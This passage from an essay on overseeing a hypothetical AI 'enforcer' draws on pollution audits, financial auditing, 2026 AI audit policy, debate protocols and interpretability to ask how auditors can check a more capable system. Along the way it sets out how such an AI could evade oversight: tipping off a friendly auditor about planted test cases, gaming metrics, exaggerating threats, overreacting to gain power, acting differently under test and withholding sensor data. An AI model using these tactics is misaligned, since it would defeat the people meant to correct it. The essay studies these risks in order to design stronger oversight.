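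The plants also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make a plant in the middle of the ranking cleaner than about 58 per cent of plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for those far over the limit.

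### How far the result carries

The researchers introduced the changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy pay helped. The changes probably depend on one another. If plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the backchecks. Without backchecks, an auditor could have taken both the higher fee and a side payment.

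The new system did not increase the number of audits filed. Around 30 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, although the official penalty for not filing was closure. Some of these plants had shut down or changed their products, and others risked the penalty.

Plants knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters harder that day. Part of the gap between audits and backchecks may therefore come from the plants' behaviour rather than the auditors' dishonesty. This is unlikely to explain the improvement under the new system, because plants there had, if anything, more reason to reduce their emissions on audit day.

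Pollution is also unusually easy to measure again, because a boiler burning the same fuel gives off roughly the same smoke ten days later, and the colleges used the same technology as the auditors. An AI enforcer's overseers could send a second team to count its data centres, but that team could not observe an invasion that the enforcer says it prevented last month.

The pollution board could also punish plants, and more scrutiny may achieve little when punishment is remote. In a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues gave early results from a second trial, in which recently retired officials roughly doubled government inspections from two a year to four. The inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, statistically indistinguishable from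 zero. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. The estimates from the two trials are too close to prove that better audits work better than more inspections, but the result fits the deterrence condition, in which raising p does little if F is small or unlikely to follow.

### Planted cases

Nobody checked the colleges that checked the auditors. However many layers of checkers the overseers added, they would still have to trust the last one. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), the economist David Rahman proposed a solution in which an employer secretly tells a worker to shirk now and then, and pays the monitor for reporting it. The monitor doesn't know when this will happen, so he can earn the money only by checking the worker.

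This solves a problem with accuracy pay. Suppose auditors examine 100 of an enforcer's claims about the surveillance it needs, and 2 of them are false. An auditor who stays at home and approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose the overseers add 5 false claims to every 100. Let m be the planted share, B the bonus for reporting a false claim and c the cost of examining a claim properly. If a proper examination always finds the fault, looking pays whenever

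m × B ≥ c.

With m at 5 per cent and c at 10, a bonus of 200 is enough. The overseers also need to fine wrong accusations, since an auditor could otherwise collect every bonus by accusing everyone. In this example, accusing everyone would earn 7 bonuses, or 1,400, but a fine of 20 for each of the roughly 93 wrong accusations would total about 1,860. The overseers already know the truth about the planted claims, but they would have to investigate the other accusations.

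Planted cases also let overseers estimate d × q, which they otherwise never see. If auditors report 30 of 50 planted false claims, d × q is about 0.6 for claims of that kind. Overseers can't tell from this number whether the auditors missed the other 20 or kept quiet about them, but both failures weaken deterrence equally.

Duflo and colleagues describe backchecks as a good substitute for Rahman's method because pollution varies at random. An auditor who hasn't measured it can't guess the reading a college will get when it rechecks, so nothing had to be planted in Gujarat.

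Rahman's method can fail if the worker tips off the monitor. An enforcer that knew which of its claims were planted could pass the list to a friendly auditor, who would then have a perfect record on planted claims and could safely ignore the real ones. The overseers would do better to run the test without involving the enforcer, by altering a copy of its records or training a spare copy of the system with a known fault. Even then, the test would include only faults that people had thought of. The enforcer's own faults might be much harder to find, so a score of 0.6 is probably optimistic.

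### Financial auditors after Enron

American law instead left companies paying their own financial auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts and earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. At the time, accounting firms mostly policed themselves by reviewing one another.

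The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The board registers the auditors of listed companies, sets their standards, inspects their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, so it does not have to please any particular audit firm. The Act also restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to companies they audit, and made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring the auditor.

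Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress instead required the partner who leads the audit to rotate, so the same firm can stay for decades. Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in force anywhere, including this one, that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Inspections seem to have helped anyway. Some countries, including China, kept the American inspectors out for years, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with others who didn't. Those who faced it were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Neither study had random assignment,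 so both are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

Inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or the controls. This figure overstates the average failure rate, because inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, but it is a poor result after two decades of inspections.

The board is less secure than its funding suggests. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The provision did not survive in the Senate, and Brundage and colleagues still treated the board as their model in January 2026. A legislature can abolish an independent checker it created, and an AI enforcer's founders could do the same to theirs.

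### AI auditing in December 2026

Outside assessments of the most advanced AI systems have so far been mostly voluntary, and developers negotiate each contract separately. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do this work full-time at specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes. Assessors need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism even when a charity pays their salaries.

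Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to be more like financial auditing. Lead auditors would own no shares in the companies they audit, people moving between auditors and those companies would wait out a cooling-off period, and fees would never depend on the result. They concede that this is not enough, because an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. They consider having audits paid for by insurers, business customers, a pool run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. They recommend none of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

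Their "auditor of auditors" would resemble the PCAOB, except that several governments could appoint and remove its directors, to make it harder for any one government to capture. They suggest it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, which amounts to a backcheck. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems, and would probably gain from more demand for audits.

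Illinois has gone furthest in law. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to check that developers follow them. The Illinois act, signed in July 2026, requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Audits start on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own stated protocols, so modest protocols make the audit easier to pass.

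The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is broader but has no legal force. Six companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that tests the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

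On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December. The board committees will aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help design a company's controls and then assess them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from a rule favouring accredited assessors, but the objection is still right. Desai's remedies are minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent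 review of quality. They would leave the developer free to choose and pay the assessor, which an audit firm has little reason to oppose.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the pollution board |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant and the pollution board |
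| US listed companies | Independent directors of the company | The company | Investors see the opinion; PCAOB inspectors can see the working papers |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Open, with standard terms to discourage shopping for a lenient auditor | Open, preferably not the audited company | Directors and executives, sometimes regulators; the public gets a summary |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | Presumably the developer | The act has rules on reporting and publishing results |
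| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | A committee of the developer's board |

Illinois and the accord both resemble Gujarat's old system in how auditors are chosen and paid, but they might work better. Six famous companies attract journalists and whistleblowers as a textile plant outside Surat does not, and an auditor caught covering up for one of them could lose its reputation everywhere. That risk may not be enough to keep auditors honest, since Arthur Andersen also had a reputation to lose.

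### Buying oversight from a licensed regulator

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, propose that AI companies still pay the firms that oversee them, but that governments hold those firms to account. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. Unlike an auditor, the private regulator would write detailed rules and continuously monitor compliance. The government would check whether each regulator was getting the required results, and withdraw the licence of any that wasn't.

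The attraction of private regulators is speed and skill. They could pay salaries that attract good engineers, and would compete to find cheaper ways of reaching the government's targets. But they might also compete on leniency, as Gujarat's auditors did. Hadfield and Clark rely on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. Suppose a lenient regulator can win an extra contract worth $10 million, and its licence is worth $100 million. Leniency then doesn't pay if the government has at least a 10 per cent chance of catching it. That seems achievable for car accidents, which are frequent enough to measure. For a disaster that might happen once in 50 years, a lenient regulator could collect fees for decades before anyone could detect its leniency from the results.

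An AI enforcer would be a particularly bad customer in such a market because a regulator might depend on it entirely. A private regulator with ten equal clients loses a tenth of its income if it angers one of them. If the enforcer were its only client, it would lose all of it. Professional rules in other fields often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues suspect that this limit may be too strict for auditors of frontier AI, because there are so few developers. The founders could keep some of the benefits of competition by buying the oversight themselves and letting several licensed firms bid for it. The enforcer could then no longer choose its regulator, but the firms would try to please the founders, who may not want to hear that the system they built is faulty.

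### Public or private auditors

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine auditing regimes in other industries to decide how to divide the auditing of advanced AI between public bodies and private firms. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance and security audits, as well as tests that only require using the model. The case for public auditors is stronger when the risk is high, the information is sensitive and safety claims are expensive to verify. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees, as in nuclear safety.

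An AI enforcer is a more extreme case than any present-day model on all three criteria. A private auditor who learned where the enforcer's surveillance was weakest would hold information that a terrorist group would pay a huge sum for. These are strong reasons to use public auditors for the core of the work. But Ohio's commission was a public body, and a national auditor of an enforcer would work for a government that benefits from some of the enforcer's mistakes. Without a client's fee, a public auditor still depends on its own government for its budget and takes its orders. The founders would therefore need auditors from several governments, and a way to stop each auditor from choosing what it examined.

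### What an enforcer's founders could copy

Random assignment is the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. There would be only one enforcer, so the founders could assign auditors to different parts of its work rather than to different companies. Suppose 12 teams from different countries audit the 100 districts in the earlier examples, about 8 each, and a random draw decides which team audits which district. If someone has captured 2 of the teams, the enforcer has only a one in six chance of getting a captured team in the district where it most needs one.

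Backchecks would make it hard to keep those teams captured. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of a backcheck by another randomly chosen team, and a captured team falsified all 8 of its reports, there would be about an 80 per cent chance that an honest team would recheck at least one that year. This assumes that only the two captured teams are dishonest and that an honest team gets the right answer.

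Paying auditors for accuracy works for things a second team can measure, such as how many laboratories the enforcer monitors or how much computing power it uses. It is harder to apply to judgements, such as whether the enforcer needed that much computing power, because two honest teams may disagree. If only the measurable items affected their pay, auditors would concentrate on those and neglect the rest. The founders could use planted cases to reward some of the neglected work, but they would probably have to pay a flat fee for the remainder and rely on the auditors' professionalism.

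The founders should also decide who will read the audit reports before any are written. In Ohio, utilities reportedly often saw draft audits long before the consumers' counsel did. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a company correct factual errors at set points, with its responses on record. An enforcer could have the same right. Each report could go to all the founding powers and to a public advocate for other countries on the same day, with a summary for everyone else. If it went only to a committee close to the developers, as under the White House accord, a small group could suppress it.

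Choosing who pays the auditor is harder. An insurer pays for disasters it failed to foresee, so it wants accurate audits, but no insurer could cover a world war. A levy on AI developers would take money from companies whose research the enforcer restricts, and those companies would want auditors to find the restrictions excessive. Neyman suggests that the night watchman might earn its own income. It could then easily afford an audit fee, but it must not be able to stop the payments.

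That leaves the founding states, which could fix their contributions by treaty for ten years at a time, so that no government could cut the auditors' budget soon after an unwelcome report or a run of years without findings. If 20 states paid equal shares, one state's refusal to pay would cut the budget by 5 per cent. The founders could go further and set up an endowment. If auditing cost $2 billion a year, the endowment would need about $67 billion, invested at 3 per cent above inflation. The founders should pay it in before the enforcer starts work, because afterwards any state that liked what the enforcer was doing could withhold its share.

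## Auditing a system more capable than the auditor

Good rules about who chooses and pays auditors can make them honest, but honest auditors can only report the faults they find. An AI enforcer could work out many things that its auditors could not, so they might fail to recognise a fault even with access to every record.

### Four obstacles to finding a fault

Suppose an AI enforcer closes a laboratory and says that the staff were about to make a dangerous virus. An auditor who wants to know whether the closure was justified could run into any of four obstacles:

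- Secrecy: the enforcer withholds its records.
- Opacity: the enforcer hands over everything, including the billions of numbers inside the neural network that made the decision, but nobody has a tool that can read them.
- Incomprehensibility: a tool turns the numbers into readable reasoning, but no human can follow it.
- No observable counterfactual: the auditor follows every step, but can't tell whether the staff would have made the virus, because the laboratory is now closed.

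A utility regulator's main obstacle is secrecy. Commissions struggled to judge what power plants paid for coal because the contracts were confidential, though an accountant could have understood them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives a similar example from criminal courts. COMPAS, a program that some American judges consult, estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It predicted only slightly better than untrained volunteers, and any statistician could have assessed it, but its developer kept the method a trade secret. A law requiring disclosure would have solved most of that problem.

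Disclosure helps much less with the other obstacles. Better tools might let auditors see how the enforcer works inside, but even perfect tools would not help them understand reasoning that is beyond them. Auditors also cannot observe what would have happened without the enforcer. This would be a problem even if the enforcer were no cleverer than they are, but a clever enforcer could make it worse by influencing the figures they use to judge it. For instance, if they counted the plots it stopped, it could let weak plots develop for longer so that stopping them looked more impressive.

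### Rost's argument from comparable minds

Tony Rost, who runs an institute that studies how to govern superintelligent AI, thinks that a large enough capability gap would defeat most checks on power, including audits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People can hold a powerful body to account only if they can evaluate its conduct independently.
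2. They can do this only if their minds are roughly comparable to those of the body they oversee.
3. While the capability gap is bounded, the various checks on the body work independently, so one can hold when another fails.
4. When the gap is radical, all the checks lose the ability they depend on, so they fail together.
5. Therefore, the usual ways of holding power to account will not work on an AI system far more capable than any human institution.

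Rost assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so the argument doesn't depend on bad motives.

Several overseers let many more faults through if they all miss the same ones. Suppose that auditors, a court and a legislature each miss 20 per cent of an enforcer's faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.8 per cent of faults get past all three. If they all miss the same faults that nobody can understand, 20 per cent get past, and a fourth body with the same limitation wouldn't help.

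Rost's own companion paper shows that the first premise is too strong. A regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works, and a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being as capable as the engineers who built them. Much of an enforcer's power is physical too, so auditors could count its data centres, satellites and weapons. But auditors can't learn from a count how many the enforcer needs, and a government that can shut the enforcer down still has to know when to do so.

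Fixed limits can also reduce how much auditors need to understand. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-based medical devices specify in advance which changes they may make without another review. An enforcer with a similar plan could keep improving itself without its certificate lapsing every few weeks. Rost warns that a system able to game its evaluations could also game such limits.

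The second premise treats judging what someone does and following how they think as the same ability. Patients can compare surgeons' survival rates without knowing any surgery. Rost discusses a theory of authority by the philosopher Joseph Raz that requires only the ability to judge what an authority does. In Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do, and they can find that out from its track record. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority, but objects that judging a track record requires a credible idea of what would have happened otherwise. It therefore matters less whether the auditor and the enforcer have comparable minds where results are visible, but many of an enforcer's most important results are attacks that never happened.

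Central banks are Rost's main example of checks that work independently of each other. A central bank publishes its minutes, its officials answer questions from legislators, and politicians choose who runs it. A bank that explains itself badly may still face tough questions, and its governor may still lose the job. Rost thinks these checks work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can tell whether the bank has met its inflation target and whether its explanations make sense.

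Most legislators couldn't set interest rates, but they can hold a central bank to its target, mainly because anyone can look up the inflation rate. Comparable minds matter when the bank misses its target and blames the price of oil, because legislators then need economists who could have worked at the bank. Plenty of those work elsewhere. An AI enforcer's overseers would have no monthly figure for prevented wars and no outside experts as able as the enforcer. The example therefore supports Rost's worry about AI enforcers better than it supports his general premise about minds. It also shows only that some checks can be stronger than others. The checks aren't fully independent, since legislators who can't understand the bank's minutes will ask worse questions.

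The fourth premise is partly true by definition, because Rost calls a gap radical if it weakens checks that work when the gap is bounded. It remains to be shown whether an AI enforcer would create such a gap and, if so, in which parts of its work. Rost also includes punishment among the checks that fail together, but an enforcer could evade punishment even if the auditors understood everything it did.

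Rost's evidence from existing institutions is suggestive at best. In the companion paper, he rated six arrangements for overseeing AI against six standards, such as accountability. American regulation of medical AI fell short on one standard, while the voluntary commitments of leading AI developers, which cover the most capable systems, fell short on all six. He accepts that weak institutions could explain this pattern just as well as the capability gap, because the medical regulator has legal powers and long experience while the commitments are voluntary. He also made all the ratings himself.

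### Checking can be far easier than finding

An auditor doesn't need to follow the enforcer's reasoning if the enforcer can supply a certificate, meaning evidence that proves its conclusion and is easy to check. For example, in July 2026 the AI model Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to settle for decades. The conjecture concerned maps that use polynomials to turn each point into another point. It held that any such map that can be undone near every point can be undone everywhere. The counterexample is a map in three dimensions for which this is false.

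The map sends three different points,

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2),

to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Nobody can undo it everywhere, because someone who starts from (−1/4, 0, 0) can't know which of the three points to return to. Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm this in a few minutes. A second, slightly longer calculation shows that the map can be undone near every point.

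In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls this "an extremely quick verification". He also thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map, because almost 1,300 terms had to cancel. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) dates its computer check to 20 July, the day of the announcement. The explanation came later, when Tao wrote his post to work out why the map exists, and even then he had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for one crucial step. Mathematicians could therefore be sure of the answer before they understood it, and auditors of a more capable system would need to be able to do the same.

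Longer results can also come with a certificate if the author writes the proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check it line by line. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Nobody could have supervised that many agents closely, but Lean confirmed the result.

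A machine check shows only that the proof supports the statement in the file. People still have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. That's manageable in mathematics, where terms have exact definitions, but nobody has an exact definition of a proportionate response to a threat.

### Interactive proofs and debate

Some claims have no short proof that a weak auditor could check, but the auditor may still be able to test them by asking questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. Suppose the enforcer claims it can distinguish two radio signals that look identical to every human expert. The auditor repeatedly picks one of the two at random and asks the enforcer which it is. An enforcer that was bluffing would be right half the time, and would get 20 answers in a row right about once in a million attempts. The auditor can therefore become almost certain that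 the signals differ without being able to see the difference, though this doesn't show that the difference matters.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In one example, a debater called Alice claims that there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 169, at least one is wrong, and the other debater, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way. After about ten rounds only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

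Irving and colleagues proved that when two AI systems debate with perfect play, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With only one AI system, the judge can settle only problems in the class NP, whose answers come with a short proof that the judge can check.

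The judge also needs to read remarkably little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analysed a debate in which one side writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single mistake, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation consists of N simple logical steps, then

bits the judge must read ≤ log₂ N + 3.

Identifying the mistaken step takes a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, and three more bits give that step's result and its two inputs. The total is about 23 bits for a million steps and about 33 for a billion.

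These theorems assume a precisely defined question, a judge who never gets the final small step wrong, and debaters with unlimited computing power. In the original theorem, even the honest side might need an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, which grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, but the debaters have to write out the whole argument instead of going straight to the disputed part.

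A dishonest debater can also exploit the method by splitting an easy question into subclaims so hard that the honest side can't find the false one, even if both sides know there is one. Researchers have seen this in experiments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, suggest a remedy in which Bob gives each of Alice's subclaims a probability. Alice must then identify a wrong probability and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither side can find a flaw, Bob wins. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, which now shows that an honest Bob can win on average with computing effort comparable to a dishonest Alice's.

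The drawback of this protection is that Alice can win only with stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities change slightly. Suppose an enforcer's warning of an attack depends on 20 independent inferences, all of which must be right. If each is 99 per cent likely, the warning is 82 per cent likely to be correct. If each is 95 per cent likely, the warning is only 36 per cent likely to be correct. Bob could defeat this warning even if it were true, and the overseers would then ignore a real attack. Rejecting uncertain arguments is the safe choice when overseers are deciding whether to let an AI system do something risky, but it may not be when the system is warning of a war.

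Debate also needs a second debater about as capable as the enforcer. Neyman's night watchman would prevent anyone from building an uncontrolled AI that capable, so the obvious candidate is another copy of the enforcer.

### Which of an enforcer's acts can carry a certificate

Some of an enforcer's conduct resembles a mathematical proof much more than the rest does.

| Question about the enforcer | What it could offer as proof | What would remain in doubt |
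|---|---|---|
| Did it stay within a list of permitted actions? | A log of its actions that a simple program can compare with the list | Whether the log is complete |
| Was its claim about a threat accurate? | Physical evidence, such as a virus sample or images of troops | What people intended, and whether they would have succeeded |
| Was its response proportionate? | A record of the milder responses it considered | Whether one of them would have worked, and how much harm was acceptable |

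Auditors can most easily certify that the enforcer stayed within its list of permitted actions. If the log has a million entries, a second AI system can point to one that isn't on the list, and a human can check just that entry. The founders would have to write the list precisely, using terms like "Do not enter a laboratory without two signed warrants" rather than "do not interfere unnecessarily". Even a perfect check of the log would miss any action the enforcer didn't record, so auditors would also need records from sensors it doesn't control.

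An enforcer can give auditors checkable proof of a threat only if it can show them the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. An enforcer might refuse to reveal how it learned of an attack because the details would help the next attacker. Even if it revealed everything, a virus sample would show that a lab's staff had made the virus, but not that they planned to release it.

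For minor threats, overseers could test what happens when the enforcer doesn't intervene. Suppose it reports 100 planned thefts of computer chips. The overseers could tell it to ignore 10 chosen at random, while police watch the warehouses. If only 2 of the 10 thefts go ahead, the enforcer is probably exaggerating. This test would be too dangerous for a suspected biological weapon, and the enforcer's accuracy about thefts may not carry over to weapons.

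Proportionality is the hardest thing to certify. Suppose the enforcer destroys a data centre to stop a forbidden training run. A critic could argue that cutting the power would have been enough, and the enforcer could reply that the building had its own generators. An auditor can help resolve that dispute by checking for generators. But if the question is whether a 5 per cent risk that cutting the power would fail justified destroying the building, checking facts can't settle it. The auditor has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and another person could reasonably disagree.

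### Experiments with weaker judges

The practical case for debate rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it with 507 people recruited online. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, then read arguments and chose again. About half started with a mistaken view of the general topic.

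In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. In the comparison condition, the judge could question a single copy, which defended one statement, true or false. The researchers also tried weaker AI models as judges.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
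| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for the single adviser and for Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be chance, but the others were statistically significant. People clearly learned something from the debates, although their accuracy of 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after reading a debate were right 74 per cent of the time, so overseers could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to a larger panel.

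The surveillance example roughly shows what these scores would mean for audits. In that example, an enforcer gained 400 units of access by exaggerating its needs, and auditors who were right 80 per cent of the time could deter it with a penalty of about 533. The penalty would have to be about 850 if auditors were right 65.3 per cent of the time, and about 1,500 at 57.6 per cent, which is more than the enforcer's allowance of 1,000. Real auditors would have more training and time than these volunteers, but an enforcer could be a far more persuasive debater than Claude Opus 4.5.

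Panels of AI judges did best when their members differed. In panels of seven copies of the same model, minority judges who were right gave up their answer during discussion 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels that mixed models from several companies, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1 per cent of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8 per cent of the time. An enforcer's overseers should probably avoid relying on a panel of identical AI judges.

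Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether people or AI models make better judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were 78.5 per cent accurate after debates about COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps AI judges. A stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 logic puzzles, a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers compared this with a version without a critic. In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The main benefit was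 that judges accepted fewer wrong answers.

In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and the judges tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but overseers could use planted faults to test both conditions before relying on a critic. They might also save time by skipping the rebuttals, because a single critique gave almost all the benefit.

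Very weak judges may do better if the two advisers cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which the advisers resolve their disagreement step by step instead of arguing. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the weakest judges and lowered it by about 3 points for stronger ones. However, cooperating advisers could agree on a falsehood.

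None of these experiments involved a capability gap as wide as the one between people and an AI enforcer. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that varied the gap in four oversight games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in computer code. Debate worked best at a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

### Looking inside the system

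Auditors could also look inside the enforcer instead of relying on what it does or says. This would be especially valuable because a system may behave differently when it recognises a test. Interpretability research addresses opacity directly by trying to explain what the numbers inside a neural network do.

According to Rost, some of these methods now work on AI models in everyday use. They identify features (patterns of activity that correspond to particular concepts), but they don't explain why the model made a decision.

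Auditors could use such features to decide where to look. If a feature linked to concealment became active while the enforcer was reporting on a weapons store, they should visit the site. If the tool showed nothing suspicious, they still couldn't rule out a fault, because it might have missed the relevant activity. Rost accepts that his conclusions would change substantially if the problem turned out to be opacity, which engineers can reduce. But a summary short enough for a person to understand may leave out the reasons that make an enforcer's decision right or wrong.

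### Where detection becomes too weak to deter

In the deterrence condition, the capability gap lowers d, the chance that auditors who examine a false claim or a forbidden act will recognise it. Suppose d is 0.8 for actions outside the permitted list, 0.4 for false threat claims and 0.1 for disproportionate responses. These figures are invented, but their order follows from how easily each can come with a certificate. With a gain of 400 and a penalty of 2,000, deterrence requires d to be at least 0.2, even if auditors examine everything and report everything they find. They would deter actions outside the list and false threat claims but not disproportionate responses, so an enforcer that wanted more power could get it by overreacting to real threats.

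The founders could reduce this weakness by turning some judgements into rules. For example, they could replace the requirement for a proportionate response with a ban on closing any laboratory for more than 30 days without a court order. A simple program could check that limit, and d would rise from 0.1 to 0.8 for long closures. But the enforcer would sometimes have to let a dangerous laboratory reopen because the court was slow.

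Improvements to the enforcer would lower d again. If each upgrade halved the chance of detecting a false threat claim, d would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 after one upgrade and to 0.1 after two. Deterrence would then fail even with perfect coverage and perfectly honest auditors. Before each upgrade, the founders could test the auditors on false claims planted using a copy of the new version. They could refuse the upgrade if the auditors detected fewer than 20 per cent of the claims. But if rival AI systems were also improving, refusing the upgrade could leave the enforcer too weak to stop them.

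## Auditors who rely on the audited system for data and tools

Auditors who depend on the audited party for information may miss most of what is wrong even if, unlike captured auditors, they report everything they find. Suppose an AI enforcer's founders assign 12 honest audit teams at random, as before, but every team gets its figures from the enforcer's own sensors. If the sensors leave out a tenth of the surveillance, all 12 teams will report the same wrong total, and every backcheck will confirm it. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could expose false readings because they measured the pollution themselves.

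Capture mainly lowers honest reporting (q), whereas dependence lowers detection (d) and sometimes coverage (p), because auditors can't examine something they don't know exists. Better rules on who selects and pays the auditors would help with capture but do little about dependence.

### Sewage companies that test their own discharges

Since 2009 the Environment Agency has required English water companies to test the treated water leaving their own sewage works, an arrangement called operator self-monitoring. *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*, an explanation by the companies' trade body, Water UK, lists the safeguards. Companies must take samples at random times, without warning the staff who run the works, and send the samples to independent accredited laboratories. The agency examines the results, audits the process and makes unannounced inspections, which more than doubled in 2025.

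An independent laboratory can test only the water it receives, so even an honest one may not notice when a company interferes with sampling. In 2019 Ofwat, which regulates water companies' prices, found that staff at Southern Water had known when samples were due and had stopped the outflow from some treatment works so that there was nothing to sample. Ofwat imposed a package of penalties and customer rebates worth £126 million.

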